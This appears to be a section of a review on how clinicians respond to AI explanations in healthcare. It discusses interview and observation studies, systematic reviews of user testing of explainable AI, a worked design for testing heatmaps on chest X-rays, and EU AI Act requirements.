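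## Interviews, ratings and long-term observation of clinicians

In an experiment, clinicians react to the explanations researchers give them. In interviews, they can describe what they would want instead, and observation can reveal what they look for when assessing a real patient. The interview and observation studies are small. They mostly recorded what clinicians like, trust or find useful, and did not test whether anyone understood the AI better.

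### Alerts in intensive care

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, none of whom had used AI-driven decision support before. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning score. Next to each prediction, it listed the three factors that supposedly contributed most.

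The clinicians valued explanations most when the patient's condition or the decision was complicated. One nurse said that moving a patient to another bed needs less explanation than telling pneumonia from a similar lung disease. Some also expected junior staff to benefit more than senior ones. Another nurse saw little point in an explanation that cited length of stay, because everyone in intensive care knows that long stays bring complications, so the explanation could be correct and still teach her nothing.

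For each of two real patients, the interviewers showed the clinicians lists from two explanation methods. In the first case, the vital sign that set off the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. In the second, it was on both lists but at different ranks. This disagreement problem, described earlier, didn't worry the clinicians much. They would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

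That is reasonable if an alert only sends someone to the bedside, since both lists lead to the same visit. It would be less reasonable if one list suggested an infection, the other suggested bleeding, and the doctor had to choose a treatment. The prototype's predictions were correct in both cases. On a real ward, nobody knows in advance whether a prediction is correct, and conflicting explanations might be a useful warning that an alert is false.

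Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked their trust to whether the tool agreed with their own view of the patient. One senior doctor preferred a list because it fitted "my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility. Even the vital sign that set off the alarm is an uncertain guide to whether an explanation is correct, because the model made its prediction before the alarm and may have relied on something else.

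Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. This may well be true, but the clinicians were predicting how their attitudes would change. Each gave only one interview, of an hour at most, about software they had never used at work.

### Electrocardiograms

Clinicians in the UK were less interested in explanations. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 of them about electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have long printed automated interpretations, which most interviewees distrusted and some had learned in training to ignore. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a monitor reported a serious heart attack that the doctor couldn't find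 on the trace.

Most nevertheless said they wouldn't need to know how a future AI reached its answer, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. An emergency doctor wanted "to know less" in practice, because staff already have too much to deal with. Others pointed out that experienced doctors also read ECGs partly by instinct. These views are close to the Validation View, but they depend on a guarantee that no hospital can give, so we can't infer from them what the same doctors would want from a system that is wrong one time in ten.

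The interviewers also defined explainability very strictly, as fully understanding every step by which an algorithm produces its output, which few doctors would have a use for. The same clinicians liked coloured traces showing which part of the ECG the algorithm had considered, so they were not indifferent to every kind of explanation. The team was developing its own explainable algorithm, so any pressure on the interviewees to please would probably have made them keener on explanations, which makes their lack of interest more credible.

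A trainee anaesthetist said that highlighting part of the trace "automatically adds weight" to the system's conclusion. Highlighting shouldn't add weight, because software can highlight part of a trace just as easily when its conclusion is wrong.

*Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez) found a similar mixture of attitudes in six interviews and 41 questionnaires. Healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trust an AI, yet they consistently asked for explanations. They may therefore want explanations for reasons other than deciding whether to trust the system.

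### Ratings of explanation methods

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to rate three kinds of explanation for an AI's predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital or could stay at home. Five of the clinicians specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each clinician assessed ten of the 50 patients, and two clinicians assessed each patient.

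One explanation was a SHAP list of feature contributions. Another, AraucanaXAI, built a small decision tree around the patient's case that can be read as if-then rules. The third came from a Bayesian network, a separate model that represents how the probabilities of different findings depend on one another. The clinicians rated two statements about each explanation from 1 to 6: that it was intuitively understandable, and that it helped them make a proper decision (actionability).

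SHAP received the highest ratings on both measures and the Bayesian network the lowest. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable method in 72% of their assessments. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% of theirs and AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud during the task, liked AraucanaXAI's decision tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors already have in mind.

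Clinicians generally rated explanations as more useful when they found them easier to understand, with correlations above 0.45 overall. But among emergency doctors rating AraucanaXAI, the correlation was only 0.17. Pairs of clinicians who rated explanations for the same patients agreed poorly, scoring below 0.4 for every method, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings may therefore depend as much on the clinician as on the explanation.

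The Bayesian network's explanations were the least popular format, though they arguably had the best claim to be correct because they come from the model itself. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the recorded training video may not have prepared people to read them. The researchers also report that SHAP matched the other model's output in all 50 cases. This is a weak test, because SHAP's contributions add up to the output by design, whether or not they are divided sensibly among the inputs.

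The clinicians agreed with the AI's prediction in 86% of assessments, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions (72%), even if they accepted every correct one. The two clinicians who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with it 90% of the time.

The wrong predictions mostly concerned borderline patients, so the overreliance may be less serious than it looks. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The clinicians said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations, so nobody can tell whether the explanations made them more likely to agree.

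### Why preference and satisfaction are weak evidence

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* asked clinicians whether explanations had improved their understanding of a model. On a scale where positive numbers mean agreement, the average response was 0.74 for feature attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the responses, which was about 1. More importantly, clinicians were estimating their own learning, and earlier sections showed that such estimates can be a poor measure of performance.

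Ratings can also change when the information stays much the same. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among medical students and the general public. People reported better comprehension and more trust with the simpler method only when it appeared as text and SHAP appeared as charts. The simpler method had no clear advantage when both used charts, so participants seem to have been responding mainly to the text.

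Patients and physicians may also prefer different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. For a sepsis alert, a causal explanation might identify an infected wound as the cause, and a mechanistic one might describe how the infection lowers blood pressure. A counterfactual one might be that the alert would not have fired if the white cell count had been normal.

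A counterfactual describes only the model, but it can appeal to a patient because it seems to offer something to change. The patient could therefore be very satisfied with it because of a false belief about what it means.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites studies in which satisfaction and understanding diverged. In one, counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's predictions of the AI. In another, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved predictions but didn't reliably make people more confident. The paper also cites evidence that doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes, which may look thorough even if a shorter list is more correct.

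Trust ratings are particularly hard to interpret because a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. If the emergency physician learns from a heatmap that the pneumonia model relies on scanner labels, she understands the model better and has good reason to trust it less. That heatmap would score lower on a trust questionnaire than one that highlighted the lung.

### Eighteen months in a children's clinic

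Sporsem and colleagues followed a team in Norway as it tried to find out what explanations clinicians needed from an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from a three-minute video. A hospital in Trondheim and its partner university had trained the AI on videos from screening programmes for infants with complications during pregnancy or birth. Cerebral palsy has no known biomarker, and specialists usually can't diagnose it confidently until a child is between one and two years old. They rely heavily on experience, and one described the assessment as a gut feeling that comes from watching the child.

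The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. The developers then showed them the AI's predictions for real patients, without explanations, and waited for questions. Three clinicians took part, and the team tested the system on nine infants. To limit the effect on treatment, the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided what to do next. One researcher spent 73 hours observing them in the clinic.

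What the clinicians wanted changed from case to case:

| Infant | AI's estimate of risk | Clinicians' view | What they did with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Agreed | They asked for nothing more. |
| 2 | 1% | Slightly worried | A specialist asked to see what the model had seen in the video. |
| 3 | 8% | No signs | They replayed the part of the video with the higher risk. |
| 8 | 76% | Low risk | They replayed the video, did a further assessment and planned closer follow-up. |

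Between the second and third infants, the developers watched the clinicians disagree about a child. One clinician, saying little, replayed a ten-second passage several times and pointed at the screen until her colleagues saw what she had seen. The developers then built a graph of the AI's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video, so the clinicians could check the AI's judgement in the same way.

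With the third infant, the graph rose towards the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. They broadly agreed with the AI on five of the remaining six infants. They strongly disagreed with it only on the eighth, and the specialist first thought she must have missed something. That infant did poorly on the further assessment, but the clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy.

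The clinicians never asked for a technical account of how the model worked. This surprised the developers, some of whom had wanted one themselves and realised they had assumed the clinicians would too. Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the graph succeeded because it let the clinicians compare the AI's assessment with their own. They connect this to evaluative AI, although the graph gave no separate evidence for and against a diagnosis.

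Like a heatmap, the graph shows where to look but not what the model responded to. The clinicians saw a clenched fist, but the model may have responded to a leg movement or the camera angle. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians project their own reasoning onto the system and then give its predictions too much weight. The specialist's first reaction to the eighth infant may be an early sign of this, or it may just be appropriate caution.

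The study also doesn't report whether any of the infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. If the eighth did, the graph may have helped the clinicians catch it early. If not, it brought the family extra appointments and worry. The hospital and the university may profit from the system, and two of the paper's authors were also informants, though neither collected or analysed the data. The case is good evidence of how these clinicians used the graph, but much weaker evidence that it improved their decisions.

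### Workflow, accountability and patients

Observation is still valuable, because nobody would have designed an experiment around the five-second graph before watching the clinicians replay a video. It also showed that replaying videos takes time, which would disappoint a hospital that bought the software to save time. Interviews can raise possible problems that an experiment in which each clinician works alone could not detect. In the Australian interviews, a junior doctor worried that such tools would become bargaining chips between clinical teams, because people trust a printed number more than a colleague's intuition.

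Interviews can also show that clinicians need information that no explanation of a single output contains. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a study by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal an AI's decisions were and what data its developers had trained it on. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work. Some clinicians learned about a system by experimenting with it.

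The Dutch participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. The specialist in Trondheim wanted to examine predictions herself partly because she would be accountable for the decision. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians order extra tests and refer patients to specialists to protect themselves against claims of negligence. An explanation that mentions an unlikely disease could therefore prompt a test without changing the diagnosis, and an experiment that recorded only diagnoses would miss this effect.

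Clinicians may also have to explain an AI's advice to the patient. In one study, a British junior doctor thought patients would be comforted to know that doctors understand their machines, but an emergency doctor had found that explaining things to patients usually made them more anxious. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, writes that EU law gives patients grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations but doesn't specify what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. A doctor could give a patient a correct list of how much each factor contributed to the AI's recommendation without making the patient any better able to decide about treatment.

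## How explanation research assesses users, and what a sound assessment requires

Few researchers who develop explanation methods test them on people, though the exact share depends on how one counts. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large research database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", which left 253 papers. Of these, 16 were off topic, and 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method on people.

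Those 128 papers are 0.7% of everything the first search found, but the true share is almost certainly higher. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers, and the second search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study" or "50 radiologists". If 5% of the unchecked papers had tested explanations with people, the share would be 5.6%. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated explanations with users.

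In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for user studies. In May 2024 they searched five databases for terms about explainable AI combined with terms about testing people. They screened 8,226 papers and checked 274 healthcare papers more closely. Of these, 84 had no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested people without relevant knowledge. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained.

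Rosenbacke et al. (2024) asked a narrower question in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* and found only ten relevant studies.

| Review | Result | What counted | Out of which papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 128 of 18,254 (0.7%) | Testing an explanation method on people | Papers on explainable AI in any field |
| Suh and colleagues | 128 of 237 (54%) | The same | On-topic papers that used certain phrases for human testing |
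| Nauta and colleagues | About 1 in 5 | Evaluating explanations with users | 300 papers from leading AI conferences |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 of 274 (30%) | Testing explanations of a real AI on suitable users, with enough detail reported | Healthcare papers left after earlier screening for user studies |
| Rosenbacke | 10 of 778 (1.3%) | Measuring how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust | Search results on explainable AI and healthcare |

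The 30% for healthcare doesn't mean that medical researchers test explanations on people more often than other researchers do, because the search selected for papers that seemed to include such tests. None of the reviews reports what share of the explanation methods intended for clinicians has been tested on clinicians, which would be the most useful figure.

### What the user studies measure

Of the 82 healthcare studies, 33 assessed understanding and about 30 assessed trust, but only one measured correctness, or how well an explanation matched the model. Seventeen of the 33 relied entirely on participants' own reports of how well they understood. Two used questionnaires to find out how participants thought the AI worked, but by the review's coding, neither of these measured correctness.

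The selection criteria may explain part of this gap. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 papers in which people had simulated the AI, because they wanted explanations subject to the limits of real software. But simulating the AI is often the easiest way to know exactly how correct an explanation is. The definition of reliance also matters. The review defines it as willingness to hand control to the machine, and counts only two studies of it. Changes in people's decisions are counted separately, and 15 studies measured how far explanations persuaded people to accept a prediction.

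Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study, medical experts could identify the most influential features from the explanation charts but still did not clearly understand the model's behaviour. Researchers who asked only whether the charts were easy to read would have missed this problem and reported a success.

Many of the studies were also too small. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, whereas the foetal age study would have needed about 80 clinicians to reliably detect the improvement it observed. Most teams wrote their own questionnaires, which makes their results hard to compare. Suh and colleagues found similar problems outside medicine. Thirteen of the 128 papers they reviewed didn't report the number of participants. Many simply asked people whether a method was explainable,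 or compared it with an alternative that had obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors.

Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring understanding. In Rosenbacke's review, five studies found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, two found that the effect varied, and three found no effect, though the review's discussion describes one of those three as inconclusive. None examined how much trust would have been appropriate. In one study of 41 clinicians, explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but didn't help them identify incorrect ones. In another, annotations on X-rays improved the diagnoses of physicians who weren't radiologists, while trust hardly changed. A researcher who measured only trust could have mistaken the first result for a benefit and missed the benefit in the second.

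In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial introducing 15 papers, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) argue that claims about explanations should match the evidence. They treat predictive performance, medical plausibility, correctness, comprehension and patient benefit as different properties. They see evidence for one as a reason to test the others, not as a substitute for those tests.

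Studies of AI in colonoscopy show why patient benefit needs separate evidence. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe trials in which AI helped doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a Spanish screening programme, AI increased the detection of some small growths, but doctors found advanced ones in 34.8% of examinations with AI and 34.6% without it. Similarly, a physician could understand a heatmap perfectly without making any decision that changes a patient's health.

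### Designing a study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps help with its pneumonia software. The users are emergency physicians, the task is to read portable chest X-rays, and the decision is whether to treat for pneumonia. The table lists the steps of a sound study and the mistake each one prevents.

| Step | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the user, task and decision. | A result from students or radiologists also holds for emergency physicians. |
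| Keep the predictions the same wherever the AI is used. | The explanation helped, when the advice that came with it was better. |
| Compare no AI, prediction alone, and prediction with explanation. | The explanation helped, when the prediction alone would have done as much. |
| Include wrong predictions. | Following the AI more often is always an improvement. |
| Include wrong explanations. | A correct explanation helped, when any highlighting would have had the same effect. |
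| Report right and wrong advice separately. | The explanation changed nothing, when a gain and a loss cancelled out. |
| Test understanding. | Physicians who decide well, or feel that they understand, know what the model relies on. |
| Compare confidence with accuracy. | More confidence is a benefit in itself. |
| Record the time taken. | The explanation helped, when physicians had only looked at the X-ray for longer. |
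| Test physicians later without AI. | Better decisions with the software mean that physicians have learned something. |

Stan and colleagues recommend the first two steps, which are to compare performance with and without explanations and to measure error detection, appropriate acceptance and rejection of advice, time, and workload. The remaining steps follow from problems in the experiments described earlier.

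The team runs the model once on 80 X-rays and stores its outputs so that the predictions stay constant. Each physician reads 20 X-rays without AI, 20 with the prediction alone, 20 with a correct heatmap and 20 with an incorrect one. To keep unusually easy images from favouring one condition, the team divides the physicians into four groups and rotates the X-rays, so that every X-ray appears in every condition but no physician sees it twice. It also randomises the order of the conditions so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

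The team has to know which heatmaps are correct. It can use the planted-shortcut procedure described earlier, with a scanner label as the shortcut. When the label drives the output, the correct heatmap highlights the label and the incorrect one highlights a lung. If physicians reject more wrong predictions with the correct heatmaps than with the incorrect ones, they have benefited from correctness itself. Equal results would mean the benefit has another source.

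Including enough wrong predictions is harder. If the AI is wrong about 20% of the X-rays, each physician sees only four wrong predictions in each condition. Suppose physicians accept 60% of wrong predictions with one format and 50% with another. The team would need about 384 responses to wrong predictions in each condition, and therefore 96 physicians, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference if all responses were independent. Making half the predictions wrong would reduce the number of physicians to about 39, but they might soon notice how unreliable the AI was and ignore it.

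The team should report physicians' results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. The AI correctly diagnoses 80 of the 100 X-rays in a test. With the prediction alone, physicians correctly diagnose 70 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20. With a heatmap added, they correctly diagnose 75 and 3. The total is 78 both times, but the heatmap has made physicians follow the AI more often without helping them judge when to do so. The team should also count missed pneumonia and needless treatment separately, because one may do much more harm than the other.

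To test understanding, the team could use forward simulation, asking physicians to predict the model's score for new X-rays, including some with the label covered. It could also ask questions that the heatmap can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. These questions matter because a physician may reject a wrong prediction just from seeing healthy lungs, without learning anything about the model.

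To measure confidence, the team would ask physicians how likely each of their diagnoses is to be right. If 75% of their diagnoses are right, a heatmap that raises their average stated confidence from 75% to 85% has made them overconfident. If physicians take 20 seconds longer with a heatmap, the team could account for the extra time by asking another group to look at the X-ray and the prediction, without the heatmap, for 20 seconds more.

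The later test without AI conflicts with the rotation, because the team can't tell what each condition taught a physician who has worked in all four. The team would have to assign additional physicians to one condition each for the whole practice period, then ask them to read new X-rays without AI some weeks later. This test could reveal harm as well as learning, since people in the architecture experiment described earlier who had seen incorrect explanations still did worse after the AI was gone.

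### Cost, speed and staged testing

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that user studies take time and money, and that suitable participants are hard to find in healthcare. Models also change faster than researchers can publish, so results such as those from the two 2026 trials of written explanations soon apply to outdated software.

Suh and colleagues answer that no company would sell a new drug without clinical trials, however sound the theory behind it. They add that researchers already measure AI accuracy with datasets that take a long time to collect and contain human biases. As discussed earlier, the drug comparison is weaker because software often changes after its trial.

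Some findings still apply after a model is updated. Whether physicians notice that a heatmap highlights a scanner label depends mainly on the physicians and the display. If a new version makes similar errors less often, a hospital can combine the effects measured for right and wrong advice with the new error rate, as in the break-even calculation for written explanations. If the new version makes different kinds of errors, or more convincing ones, the old results may no longer apply.

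Teams can also reduce the work involved by testing in stages. They can begin with computed checks, such as whether a heatmap changes when the model's parameters are randomized or whether it shows a planted shortcut. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say that developers should test some mathematical properties of an explanation method before involving users. Next, a few physicians can think aloud while using the display, which may be enough to show that they misread the colours. When participants are scarce, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider a thorough qualitative study more informative than a quantitative one with a handful of people.

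In simple proxy tasks, students or lay volunteers, who cost much less than clinicians, predict a model's outputs or use explanations to make an easier decision. These tasks are useful for finding confusing displays, but they can lead researchers to choose the wrong display. In the skin trial, written explanations had the largest average gain among lay people and the smallest among physicians, though among physicians the difference from the prediction alone was not significant. Predicting an output is also a different skill from recognising that it is wrong.

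A failure at an early stage isn't always decisive either, because physicians may find a use for an explanation that confuses volunteers. But if a heatmap looks the same after the model's parameters are randomised, researchers can safely drop it before recruiting physicians.

The full study would then be necessary only for the few explanations that remain. Large trials of clinical AI are possible: Baydili and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy with 23,861 participants. They also find that researchers in gastroenterology rarely assess clinicians' understanding when they evaluate explanations. Adding a short test of understanding to a trial that is already recruiting doctors would probably cost much less than running a separate experiment. After an update, the hospital could repeat a small part of the study with a fixed set of X-rays.

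### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs certification by an outside body. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

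Patients have weaker rights. Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for uses listed in Annex III of the act. The list includes triage of emergency patients but not medical diagnosis in general, so the right is narrower than Ankolekar suggests. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people a right to information about the logic of decisions, but only when they are based solely on automated processing. In medicine, a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which should protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

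In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), a legal commentary, they will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The requirements for devices may still change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators exempted machinery from direct application of the act but agreed to only a limited mechanism for medical devices. Under the final text, some requirements will not apply where device law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

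Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR prescribes a test of whether clinicians or patients understand an explanation. Article 14 of the AI Act describes what overseers must be able to understand but doesn't specify how a developer should demonstrate that they do. Ankolekar proposes checking whether patients can answer basic questions after a consultation. The questions might cover what the system recommended, how confident it was, what its main limitations are and what alternatives the patient has.

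A proposed revision of EU medical device law could reduce the pressure to test people. The medical technology part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* says that manufacturers could rely more on published literature and on non-clinical evidence, including computer-based studies. Such studies could provide evidence that an explanation is correct, but they could not establish that a physician understood it.
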